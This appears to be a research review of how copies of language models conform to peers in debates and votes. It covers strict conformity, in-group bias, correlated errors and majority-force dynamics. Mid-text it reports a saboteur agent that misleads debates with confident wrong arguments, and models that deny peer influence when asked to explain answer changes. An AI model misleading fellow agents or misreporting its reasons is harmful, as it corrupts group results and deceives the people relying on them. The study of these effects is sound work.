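| Changed its answer without seeing peers | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing bare answers | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Kept it in both of those chats, but adopted a peer's answer after reading reasoning | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
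| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

After seeing their peers' bare answers, 46.9% of the copies changed their own, but more than half of those also changed when they saw no peers. Hao and colleagues reserve the term "strict conformity" for the second row of the table, where copies changed their answer only when they saw their peers' answers. These 960 cases are 29.3% of the 3,277 in which the copy kept its answer in private revision. Slightly more of these changes corrected a wrong answer than replaced a right one. Whether it was reasonable to follow the peers is a separate question that depends on how many of them were right.

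The sorting relies on one private revision per copy, a weakness that Hao and colleagues acknowledge in part. A copy that keeps its answer once might change it the next time, still without seeing its peers' answers. If it happens to change in the chat that shows those answers, and lands on one of them, the change counts as strict conformity. That should happen fairly often, because copies of one model tend to favour the same few answers. The sorting also errs in the other direction, because a copy that changes its answer in private revision goes in the first row even if its peers would have swayed it. A second private revision for each copy would show how much of the 29.3% is chance.

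The researchers repeated the experiment with two more recent models, and the results differed widely.

| Model | Pairs of copy and question | Changed without seeing peers | Strict conformity among those that kept their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 705 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

The last column's figures for DeepSeek and Qwen are derived from Hao and colleagues' counts. The samples differ in size because each model's copies disagreed on a different number of questions. Qwen3-Plus changed about three-quarters of its answers when it reconsidered them alone, but only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers. Peers seem to have made its copies less likely to change their answers, so subtracting one rate from the other doesn't measure their influence. With DeepSeek and Qwen3-Plus, strict conformity corrected wrong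 answers about as often as it spoiled right ones.

Reading peers' reasoning helped individual copies of GPT-4o. On the disputed questions, their accuracy was 36.9% at the start, 42.2% after private revision and 45.9% after reading the peers' reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the group's vote was right 77.35% of the time after either private revision or the exchange of reasoning. The exchange corrected 107 votes that were wrong after private revision, but it also changed 107 correct votes to wrong ones. It also used 57% more tokens.

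### Where debate came out ahead

Li and colleagues got a different result in a follow-up to their main count of collapses and corrections. They tested ten small open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and two of those models also on SuperGPQA, a broader graduate-level test. Debate and private revision both started from the same saved first answers, so differences in those answers could not affect the comparison. In private revision, each copy got the debate prompt with only its own previous reply.

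Private revision was less accurate than debate in all twelve settings, by between 1.44 and 4.81 percentage points. It led to fewer collapses onto a wrong answer in every setting, but it also turned more correct majorities into ties and corrected fewer wrong ones. The researchers counted ties as wrong answers in this follow-up, but had settled them alphabetically in their main study.

Suppose two of three copies start with the right answer, and one of them then switches to a wrong answer that no other copy gave. The panel now has three different answers, so none wins the vote. In a debate, that copy might have stayed with its peers, or they might have drawn it back. Counting the tie as wrong penalizes the panel as much as if all three copies had agreed on an error. Li and colleagues therefore rescored the answers with partial credit for ties. A three-way tie that includes the right answer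 earns one third, the average score from picking one of the tied answers at random.

With that credit, the difference ranged from 1.62 points in favour of debate to 0.38 points in favour of private revision. Phi-4-mini's gap shrank from 4.81 points to 1.27, and Gemma 3 4B's 3.28-point gap disappeared. Debate's advantage remained statistically clear in seven of the twelve settings. When ties counted as wrong, two models given a neutral prompt to review their own work still scored about 2.5 points lower than they did with debate, so the odd wording of a debate prompt without any peers doesn't explain the original gap.

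The researchers made the same comparison in their 11 runs with reasoning models. Private revision produced fewer right answers in all 11, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. The differences ranged from 1 to 50 answers out of 1,324, but ties were counted as wrong, so some of the differences would probably shrink too if ties were counted differently.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

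Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies scored ties. Bertalanič and Fortuna always broke ties, and when Li and colleagues give credit for them, debate leads by at most 1.62 points. It is still unclear why debate was slightly better in one study, level in another and worse in the third.

Panel size may be part of the answer, since the panels had three, five and ten copies. Suppose that each copy, revising alone, is right half the time and otherwise picks one of two wrong answers with equal probability. If the copies err independently, three copies give three different answers 19% of the time. Their vote is right 50% of the time if ties count as wrong and 56% if ties earn partial credit. For ten copies, the figures are about 67% and 73%. Real copies share many errors, so they would gain less from more voters. Private revision should still benefit more from a larger panel than debate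 does, because debate makes the votes more alike.

The number of peers that a copy reads seems to matter less. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had each copy of Qwen read two, four or nine peers, accuracy on GSM-Hard was 59.7%, 56.7% and 58.8%, respectively. Ten copies voted every time, so this doesn't test the effect of having fewer voters.

The prompts also differed. In the ten-copy panels, the copies wrote short first answers and saw only brief extracts of their peers' reasoning, so a second attempt had plenty to fix and the peers had little room to make a good case. Li and colleagues showed each copy its peers' responses from the previous round. In their main study, they also told copies to defend their answers unless they found a real error, which may keep a copy from giving up a right answer because of a bad argument.

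The studies also differed in the models they used. Qwen3-8B, the one model in both, showed little difference between debate and private revision. In reasoning mode, it scored 90% with debate and 87% with private revision on 100 MMLU-Hard questions, and 72.0% and 73.6% on GSM-Hard. In the MMLU-Pro run by Li and colleagues, private revision got 8 fewer answers right than debate out of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

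An experiment that could settle this would use the same models and the same saved first answers in every condition, with panels of three, five and ten copies. Each copy would revise its answer in a debate, after seeing only its peers' answers without their reasoning, after reading unrelated reasoning, and several times in private to measure how often it changes its answer by chance. The researchers would repeat this with both styles of prompt and set the length limit high enough for every reply to finish. They could compare tie rules without extra runs by scoring the same saved answers under each rule. They could also regroup the private revisions into panels of any size, because those copies never read one another's answers.

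If the number of voters explains the conflict, private revision should improve relative to debate in every model as the panel grows, regardless of the tie rule. If the prompt explains it, the gap between the two methods should change with the wording and stay about the same from three copies to ten. A fair test would also give both methods the same number of tokens. Debate used two to three times as many in the ten-copy panels, and private revision could use the extra tokens for more voters or longer reasoning.

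## When does a copy give way, and to whom?

Peers lead a copy to change some answers it would have kept on its own. Whether it should change them depends on how reliable the peers are and whether they err independently.

### When switching is the better bet

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, that are equally likely to be correct at the start, and each agent is right 70% of the time when it answers alone, with independent errors. One agent answers A and then learns that two peers answered B. If A is correct, the agent was right and both peers were wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. If B is correct, the agent was wrong and both peers were right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The chance that A is correct is therefore 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.147), or 30%, so the agent should switch to B.

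If the two peers always err together, the second peer's answer adds no information, and both cases have probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A is then 50% likely, so the agent has no reason to switch. If the peers share one answer half the time and answer independently the other half, A is about 43% likely.

Copies of one model lie somewhere between these cases, since shared weights lead them to make many of the same mistakes. The copy reading its peers' votes shares those weights too, so two votes for B mostly show that B is the model's usual answer to the question. Switching to B makes sense if the model's usual answer is right more often than its unusual ones. But even a hundred more copies answering B would only confirm that B is the usual answer, which may be wrong.

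Whether an agent should switch also depends on its confidence in its own answer. Each independent, 70% reliable peer that answers B multiplies the odds of B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Against two such peers, an agent should keep A only if it was more than 84% sure of A beforehand. That threshold rises to 93% against three peers and 99.7% against seven. Soffer and colleagues used seven scripted peers, all wrong. A model that assumed those peers were independent and fairly reliable would be reasoning correctly if it followed them. The experimenters count the switch as an error because they know the script is wrong, so a conformity rate partly measures how much a model trusts unfamiliar peers.

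### How much weight models give to advisers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on problems of almost this form. In one task, a model classified a start-up as suited to venture capital or to conservative investment. It received one fact that pointed to the right category 70% of the time, and the decisions of one to three advisers, each also right 70% of the time. The reliability was 66.7% in a diagnosis task and 55% in a legal task.

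The researchers estimated how heavily the models weighted each source, on a scale where 1 is the correct weight under probability theory. The last column below converts the adviser weight into a reliability. An adviser who is right with probability q should add ln(q / (1 − q)) to the log-odds of the option it recommends. Multiplying that term by the estimated weight gives the log-odds of the reliability the models acted on.

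| Task | Stated reliability | Weight on own evidence | Weight on advisers | Adviser reliability implied by the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Diagnosis | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |

In the investment task, which matches the worked example, the models gave their peers too little weight. They still chose the more likely option 85% of the time when the evidence favoured it by 70 to 30.

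Zhong and colleagues interpret the legal result as a pull toward the group, similar to normative influence, that appears when evidence is weak. A weight of 1.55 amounts only to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as one who is right 58% of the time. The implied reliabilities vary less than the stated ones, so the models may have adjusted too little to the numbers in the prompt. That doesn't explain why advisers counted for more than the model's own evidence in the legal task, where both were equally reliable. When the evidence there was exactly balanced, the models sided with their own evidence only 40% of the time, against 61% in the investment task. But each reliability level was paired with a different scenario, so the legal setting may have caused the difference. Calling the advisers humans or AIs in the prompt made no measurable difference in any task.

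### How many peers, and whether they all agree

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. They repeated questions that a model had answered correctly alone, this time after one to nine scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. Models adopted that answer more often as the number of participants grew. When the participants instead gave randomly chosen answers, adding more of them barely affected the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, so it was the participants' agreement that misled the model rather than the longer dialogue.

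Part of the effect seems to come from repetition. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen the same option. Conformity fell substantially, even though both versions gave the same information. They had noticed that the model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, was concentrated on the repeated answers.

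Adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The effect was smaller in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with. This reduction would be unexpected if errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, because a vote for C would then hardly affect the choice between A and B.

Current frontier models also respond more to larger groups, up to a point. In the word-choice experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, a single peer that named one of the model's own less common answers raised that word's share by 22 percentage points on average, a little under half the effect of ten peers. Nearly all of the increase came with the first five peers, and GPT-6 Sol moved less with ten than with five. With ten peers, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

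Soffer and colleagues varied the number of dissenters on questions with a single right answer. They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. These included a text version of Asch's line judgments, school science and MMLU questions, and logical deduction. Each model first answered an item alone. If it was right, it saw the item again in a fresh chat, below seven single-letter peer answers.

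With seven wrong peers and no group labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3%. When one of the seven gave the right answer, the rate was 14.1%, a difference well within chance. In Asch's experiments, one such ally removed most of the errors. Five of the 12 models conformed more with an ally, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 percentage points. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less with an ally, though by no more than 3.5 points.

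| Model size | No right peers | 1 of 7 right | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 billion (2 models) | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| 7–14 billion (6 models) | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 27–72 billion (4 models) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The table shows the percentage of trials in which models adopted the wrong majority's answer, averaged over the eight tasks for which the researchers tried every number of allies. The smaller models mostly kept adopting the wrong answer until its supporters were nearly outnumbered. Soffer and colleagues contrast this with the human pattern, in which one dissenter is enough to break conformity. But in the worked example, counting votes is the recommended approach for independent and equally reliable peers. A model that has answered A should be undecided when three peers also say A and four say B, and the smaller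 models' rates fall sharply around that point.

### Doubt and hard questions

The worked example implies that a copy should defer more when it is less sure, and the small models behaved that way. Zhu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option before it saw any peers' answers. Models were initially more confident on questions where they never gave way, however many peers they faced, than on questions where they gave way at least once. The difference was statistically significant for every model.

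Difficulty has a similar effect. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, Llama-3-8B's accuracy correlated at −0.777 with its conformity, so it tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate. For each model, Soffer and colleagues ranked the nine tasks by how hard they were for the other 11 models, and each model tended to conform more on the harder tasks.

Some of this follows from how the experiments select questions. Both studies kept only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so some lucky guesses are counted as knowledge that the model should defend, and more of them come from hard subjects. The tendency is still a problem for a panel of copies, because each copy defers most readily on the questions its peers are most likely to get wrong.

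Larger models resist wrong peers better, and most of the difference seems to come from knowing more. In Soffer and colleagues' data, model size had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of items a model solved alone. Its rank correlation with conformity was −0.47, which could be chance with 12 models.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured how often models deferred to peers who were right as well as peers who were wrong. They gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, along with the answers of six scripted peers. The table lists the models for which they reported both rates at more than one size.

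| Model | Wrong answers repaired when all six peers were right | Right answers lost when all six peers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2-7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen2-72B corrected mistakes about twice as often as it gave up right answers. Llama-3.1-70B gave up few right answers but corrected hardly more mistakes, so its low conformity rate partly reflects a tendency to keep its answer whether or not its peers are right. A panel needs models that correct mistakes more often than they give up right answers, and the gap between those two rates is widest in the larger Qwen and Llama models.

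Weng and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 24.4% of its right answers to wrong ones after seeing peers answer wrongly, and Gemma2-27B changed 39.7%. Across the five largest models of each series, the average was 23.5%. They counted changes to any wrong answer, not just the one the peers gave, and had no control in which models revised their answers privately. Their rates therefore include changes that peers may not have caused, and they aren't comparable with Soffer and colleagues' 13.3%.

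### Confident peers

Zhu and colleagues rewrote the same wrong answer in several tones. Models conformed more to a conversational phrasing ("I think it is Kings") than to the bare answer, and more still to a confident one ("I am sure it is Kings"). Llama 3 and Gemma 2 conformed less to hesitant peers than to neutral ones, but Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more. For those two models, the extra words apparently had more effect than the doubt they expressed.

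Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, had one agent in a live debate argue coherently and confidently for wrong answers. This lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. The saboteur was more effective when it could choose the best of several drafts or cite retrieved documents, even poor ones, because its arguments then looked more credible. An honest copy doesn't choose its arguments to mislead, so these figures are better evidence of how far a group can be pushed than of how far it usually drifts.

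A peer's confidence can also help predict when a copy will correct its answer. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among two to five copies of Llama-3-8B and estimated each copy's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. It scored every pair of copies by how confident the peer was and whether it disagreed with the reader. The score ranked exchanges in which a wrong reader became right above other exchanges 74% to 86% of the time. Disagreement alone probably accounts for much of this, since a peer with the same wrong answer seldom prompts a correction. The copies never saw the confidence values, so the experiment doesn't show that they gave more weight to more confident peers.

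### Peers who were right or wrong before

In another of Weng and colleagues' experiments, the six peers answered several earlier questions correctly and then got the last one wrong. The model received no feedback, so it could judge its peers only by its own view of their answers. The five largest models lost 31.3% of their right answers, compared with 23.5% when the peers had no history. For Llama-3-70B, the loss grew from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. Deferring more to peers with a good record is reasonable, and a copy that has agreed with its peers on several easy questions may be less ready to doubt them on a hard one.

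The models made more errors in the reverse case, where the peers began with wrong answers and ended with the right one. They missed 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, and Llama-3-70B missed 69.9%. The models abandoned a right answer that their peers also gave, apparently because they had come to distrust those peers. When only three of the six peers followed this pattern, Llama-3-70B missed 32.6%. A bigger majority therefore made the model more likely to reject a right answer, so this result is not evidence that larger wrong majorities attract more followers.

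Weng and colleagues also asked two models why they had changed their answers in 514 cases. Llama-3-70B admitted the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases. Qwen2-72B denied it in 253 of 260, usually adding that it would give the same answer again. Since both models had changed their answers, the difference mainly shows how unreliable such explanations are and is little help in judging how much either model was influenced.

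### Peers from the model's own group

Soffer and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's response depends on who its peers are. They added a sentence to the instructions that assigned the model to a group, and they labeled each peer's answer. The labels identified peers by arbitrary team (Blue or Green), by whether they were AI assistants or humans, or by model family, either the model's own (Llama, Gemma or Qwen) or GPT.

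| Label on the seven wrong peers | Own group, answer only | Other group, answer only | Own group, step by step | Other group, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Blue or Green | 16.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| AI assistant or human | 17.4 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| No labels | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The figures are the percentages of trials in which a model adopted the wrong answer. In the last two columns, the model was told to explain its reasoning before answering.

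Models followed their own group somewhat more than unlabelled peers and followed another group much less. The rise for the model's own family was not statistically significant, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 12. Ten of the 12 models moved in the expected direction. Soffer and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to Llama-3.2-3B, which gave way to unlabelled peers 40.8% of the time and conformed less under every label. Without that model the rise is 4.4 points and clearly significant, but an exclusion chosen after seeing the data deserves less confidence than a planned one. The comparison between the model's own family and GPT is firmer because the gap is 9.5 points and both conditions use the same instructions, whereas the unlabelled condition lacks the sentence about groups.

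An arbitrary team colour had at least as much effect as the model family. A colour carries no information about reliability, so the models probably weren't weighing how reliable their relatives are. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training text, which is full of people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders. They add that it doesn't look like ordinary sycophancy, since a tendency to please would not lead a model to discount the Green team. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues that the paper cites, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it did not.

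Unlike majorities of other outsiders, a wrong human majority swayed models about as often as an unlabelled one. This may be because models assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, or because their training rewards taking people seriously.

The effect of an ally who gave the right answer also depended on the ally's group label. When a wrong majority came from the model's own group, a right answer from a fellow member left conformity at 16.4%. A right answer from an outsider raised it to 21.4%, even though the wrong answer had one fewer supporter. Against a wrong majority from another group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%.

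Claims of trustworthiness affected models even more. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt said the wrong peers had a safety certification and fell to 6.2% when it said they lacked one. The most harmful combination, at 35.8%, was a certified model facing a certified wrong majority and one uncertified peer with the right answer. The model could not check the certificate, which was only a label in the prompt.

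### Is a relative the same as a copy?

Models in the same family can be quite different. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B have different weights and know different amounts, so a model told that its peers are Llama models can't infer that they would make the same mistakes. Soffer and colleagues never told a model that its peers were copies of it, so their results don't show how it would respond.

A model could plausibly follow its copies either more or less than it follows other peers. If it treats peers by group membership, it might follow its copies most of all, since no group is closer. If it reasons about shared errors, it would count seven copies as little more than one source. It might also notice that the situation is odd. Soffer and colleagues had each model pick its most probable token at every step, so real copies given the same prompt would nearly always have given the model's own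 right answer. If all seven disagreed with it, that would suggest that they had read something it had not, or that someone had tampered with them.

Copies might also recognise one another without a label. Soffer and colleagues cite G. and Lindsey (2026) as finding that post-training leads models to distinguish their own text from that of other models. Peers who answer with only a letter give a model no text to recognise, but peers in a live debate write whole paragraphs. A direct test would label the same wrong answers and reasoning as coming from a copy of the model being tested, another model in its family, or a model from a different developer. It would also need a fourth version that tells the model whether the peers' errors are independent, to separate loyalty to the group from judgment about the evidence.

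### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking for an explanation before the answer halved average conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Writing out the solution gives a model something to check the peers' answer against, which helps most when the model can solve the problem. Within each model, conformity still rose with question difficulty. Small models also began to conform gradually less as the number of allies grew, whereas without reasoning their conformity had barely changed until the wrong answer was close to losing its majority.

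In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, reasoning made models' preference for their own group much smaller in absolute terms but did not remove it. With reasoning, models still adopted the wrong answer in 8.1% of trials when it came from their own group and in 5.6% when it came from another, a statistically clear difference. For model families, the rates were 8.1% and 4.7%. The report is therefore somewhat generous in saying that reasoning neutralised most of the group effects, a claim based on neither the increase for the model's own group nor the decrease for another group remaining significant on average.

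Models that conform less to wrong peers can also conform less to right ones. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu in which step-by-step reasoning made models less willing to accept a consensus even when it was correct. Soffer and colleagues could not detect this effect in their own experiment because every majority in it was wrong. They also tested ordinary chat models instructed to reason, not models trained to reason at length.

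## How does a lean that all copies share become unanimity?

A model that only slightly prefers one answer can produce a panel that gives that answer almost every time. A majority vote magnifies a small preference by keeping only the most popular answer, even if the copies never read one another's responses. If they do read them, they can also move toward the more popular answer, round after round, until few or none disagree.

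### Votes without any contact

Suppose a model has to choose between A and B, has no good reason to prefer either, and picks A 55% of the time. Its copies answer separately and the majority decides.

| Copies voting | Chance that the majority picks A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Over 1,000 decisions of this kind, a single copy picks A about 550 times and a panel of 101 copies picks it about 840 times. The copies don't influence one another, and in a typical vote about 45 of the 101 still choose B. A user who sees only the panel's decision can't tell how narrow the margin was.

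The same arithmetic applies to a lean toward a right or wrong answer, so voting makes a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong. Voting doesn't make the copies unanimous, though. The chance that all 101 copies in the example pick A is far below one in a trillion.

### What ten copies are worth

These figures assume that the voters err independently. Copies of one model draw their answers separately but from the same probabilities, so their errors tend to fall on the same questions. On a test of 100 questions, a model might always get 60 right, always get 20 wrong, and guess between a right and a wrong option on the last 20. Each copy would score about 70%. If 101 voters with that score erred independently, their majority would almost never be wrong. But a majority vote among 101 copies of this model would still score about 70%,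 because the copies all agree on 80 questions and the vote is a coin toss on the other 20.

The correlation r measures this overlap. It is 0 if two copies err independently and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. If one copy gets a share p of the questions right, and two copies both get a share P right, then

r = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, p is 0.70 and P is 0.65 (the 60 certain questions plus a quarter of the 20 guesses), so r is 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76.

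Correlation multiplies the variance of the panel's average by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of copies. The panel is therefore only as steady as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. At r = 0.5, ten copies are worth about 1.8 independent voters, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of copies is worth more than 2. At r = 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6. In the example they are worth 1.3. The formula describes how much the panel's results vary by chance, and it doesn't say how often the majority is right. In the example voting brings no gain at all, because the copies differ only where they are guessing.

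### How often copies make the same mistake

The ten Qwen2.5-7B copies in each of Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels were far from independent. On MMLU-Hard, a single copy was right 57.3% of the time, but before any discussion, an average of 87.2% of the copies in a panel gave the same answer. If the copies had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options, that average would have been just under 60%.

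Only 12.8% of the answers differed from their panel's most common answer, but 42.7% of the answers were wrong, so at least 70% of the wrong answers must have matched their panel's most common answer. This assumes that copies in the panels were initially as accurate as the single copy that the researchers tested separately.

Counts from Hao and colleagues allow a rougher estimate for GPT-4o. Five copies gave the same answer to 3,852 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and the panel's vote after private revision was wrong on about 1,110 questions. If the vote on the other 1,048 questions was right about as often as a single copy was (42.2%), all five copies had started with the same wrong answer in some 500 of the 1,110 errors. Discussion had little chance of correcting those errors because no copy had started with the right answer. The copies ran at temperature 0, which makes them agree more than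 they would at ordinary settings.

Both models date from 2024. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but its copies may have a larger or smaller fraction of the remaining ones in common.

### A number for the pull of the majority

Copies in the minority keep their answers in a vote, but they can abandon them after reading the other copies' answers. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this process in groups of up to 1,000 copies. They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the newest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

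Half of the copies in a group began with the option "k" and half with "z". The software picked one copy at random, showed it the current choices of all the others under made-up names, and asked it to choose one of the two options. It repeated this until all the copies agreed or each had had about ten turns on average. The copies had no memory and didn't see their own earlier choice. The software also swapped the two letters at random, so a model's preference for one letter couldn't build up.

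The prompt didn't ask for agreement, although it did call the other agents "your friends". Changing the wording barely affected how the most capable models behaved.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly toward agreement but didn't reach unanimity in the time allowed.

The researchers describe the group by m, the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second. An even split gives m = 0 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The probability that a copy picks the first option is then close to

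P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where β is the majority force and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The formula fitted nine of the ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went somewhat against narrow majorities.

Equivalently, the odds of picking the first option are e^(2βm). In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, m = 0.2. With β = 0, the copy ignores its peers and picks either option with equal probability. With β = 1, it picks the more popular option about 60% of the time, which matches that option's share of the group. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time.

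### The threshold at 1

This explains why β = 1 is the dividing line. The majority grows if copies pick its option more often than that option's current share of the group, and shrinks if they pick it less often. When every copy updates once, the expected new value of m is tanh(βm). The table shows the result of applying this rule repeatedly to a group that starts with 55% on one option, ignoring random variation.

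| Round | β = 0.8 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 57.4% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 61.0% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 65.9% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 79.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 92.7% | 99.7% |

At β = 0.8 the lean dies out. At β = 1.5 it grows until m is about 0.86, so 93% of the copies hold one option and 7% hold the other. The same rule appears in a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others and a common direction appears only below a certain temperature.

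At β = 1.5, a copy still picks the other option 4.7% of the time even when all its peers agree, so a group of 50 will usually contain two or three dissenters. Full agreement comes easily only if the expected number of dissenters is below one. Since a copy dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), a group of N copies needs a β of at least ½ ln N, which is about 1.2 for ten copies, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. Below it, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with the size of the group.

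The threshold is less sharp in small panels. Three copies that each pick one of two answers with equal probability will all agree a quarter of the time, so unanimity in a debate among three copies isn't evidence of a strong majority force.

### Is there a limit to group size?

For most of the ten models, β fell as groups grew, while the β needed for unanimity rose. Unanimity becomes very unlikely beyond the group size where the two values meet.

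| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 copies |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the threshold in the largest group tested. Direct evidence at this size is thin, since GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement among 1,000 copies comes from a single simulation. In one run with 150 copies of Llama 3 70B, the researchers split a group by opinion whenever it failed to agree. This left smaller groups that did agree, including one of 25 copies.

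Models with better MMLU scores had higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with the roughly 200 relationships that people are thought able to maintain, but choosing a letter from a list has little in common with keeping a friendship. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

It is unclear why the majority force weakened. De Marzo and colleagues found no major drop in the models' performance on simple counting tasks with longer lists, and concluded that the weakening has to do with the social content of the prompt. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines their results and attributes the limit to perception instead. In its analysis, copies follow a three-to-one majority every time at every group size, and only narrow majorities become harder to read as the list grows. If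 that is right, one value of β can't describe a large group. At β = 1, for example, the formula gives a copy only a 73% chance of following a three-to-one majority.

The limit may also be specific to the older models or to meaningless options. In a later study of opinions, the majority force held steady or rose slightly as groups of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini grew from 20 to 500 copies.

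### When the copies lean one way and the majority the other

Choosing between k and z has no right answer. A copy that follows the majority has no view of its own to give up, and it can't see what it chose before. So the first study shows how strongly models follow a majority when nothing else guides them, which is different from what Asch measured.

The later study gave the copies something to give up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions. Most were political or social, such as mandatory against voluntary voting, and a few were trivial, such as cats against dogs. The procedure was the same, but the researchers no longer cancelled out the models' preferences. They added a lean, h, to the formula:

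P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The lean h is on the same scale as m, so a copy with h = 0.2 in an evenly split group behaves as an unbiased copy would in a group split 60 to 40. If β is 3, it picks its preferred option 77% of the time.

If such a group starts out evenly split, it moves to near-unanimity for the preferred option. But if more than about 65% of the copies start with the other option, about 99% end up choosing it, even though every copy leans the other way. This second outcome is possible only if the majority force β is above 1 and the lean h is weak enough. The limit for h rises from about 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3, so a stronger majority force can override a stronger lean.

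Gemma 3 27B behaved this way in groups of 50. From an even split, its copies always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70% of them started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, virtually all runs ended there. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the copies returned to renewable energy from every starting point. Llama 3.1 8B showed no trap on the gender question.

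According to the fitted values, groups of Gemma 3 27B copies could get stuck on the side the model disfavours for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The figure was about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test this, the researchers drew 20 pairs at random for each of the nine models and started each group with 95% of its copies on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured side. However, rewording the prompt shifted some of the fitted values, so which pairs are vulnerable depends partly on the wording.

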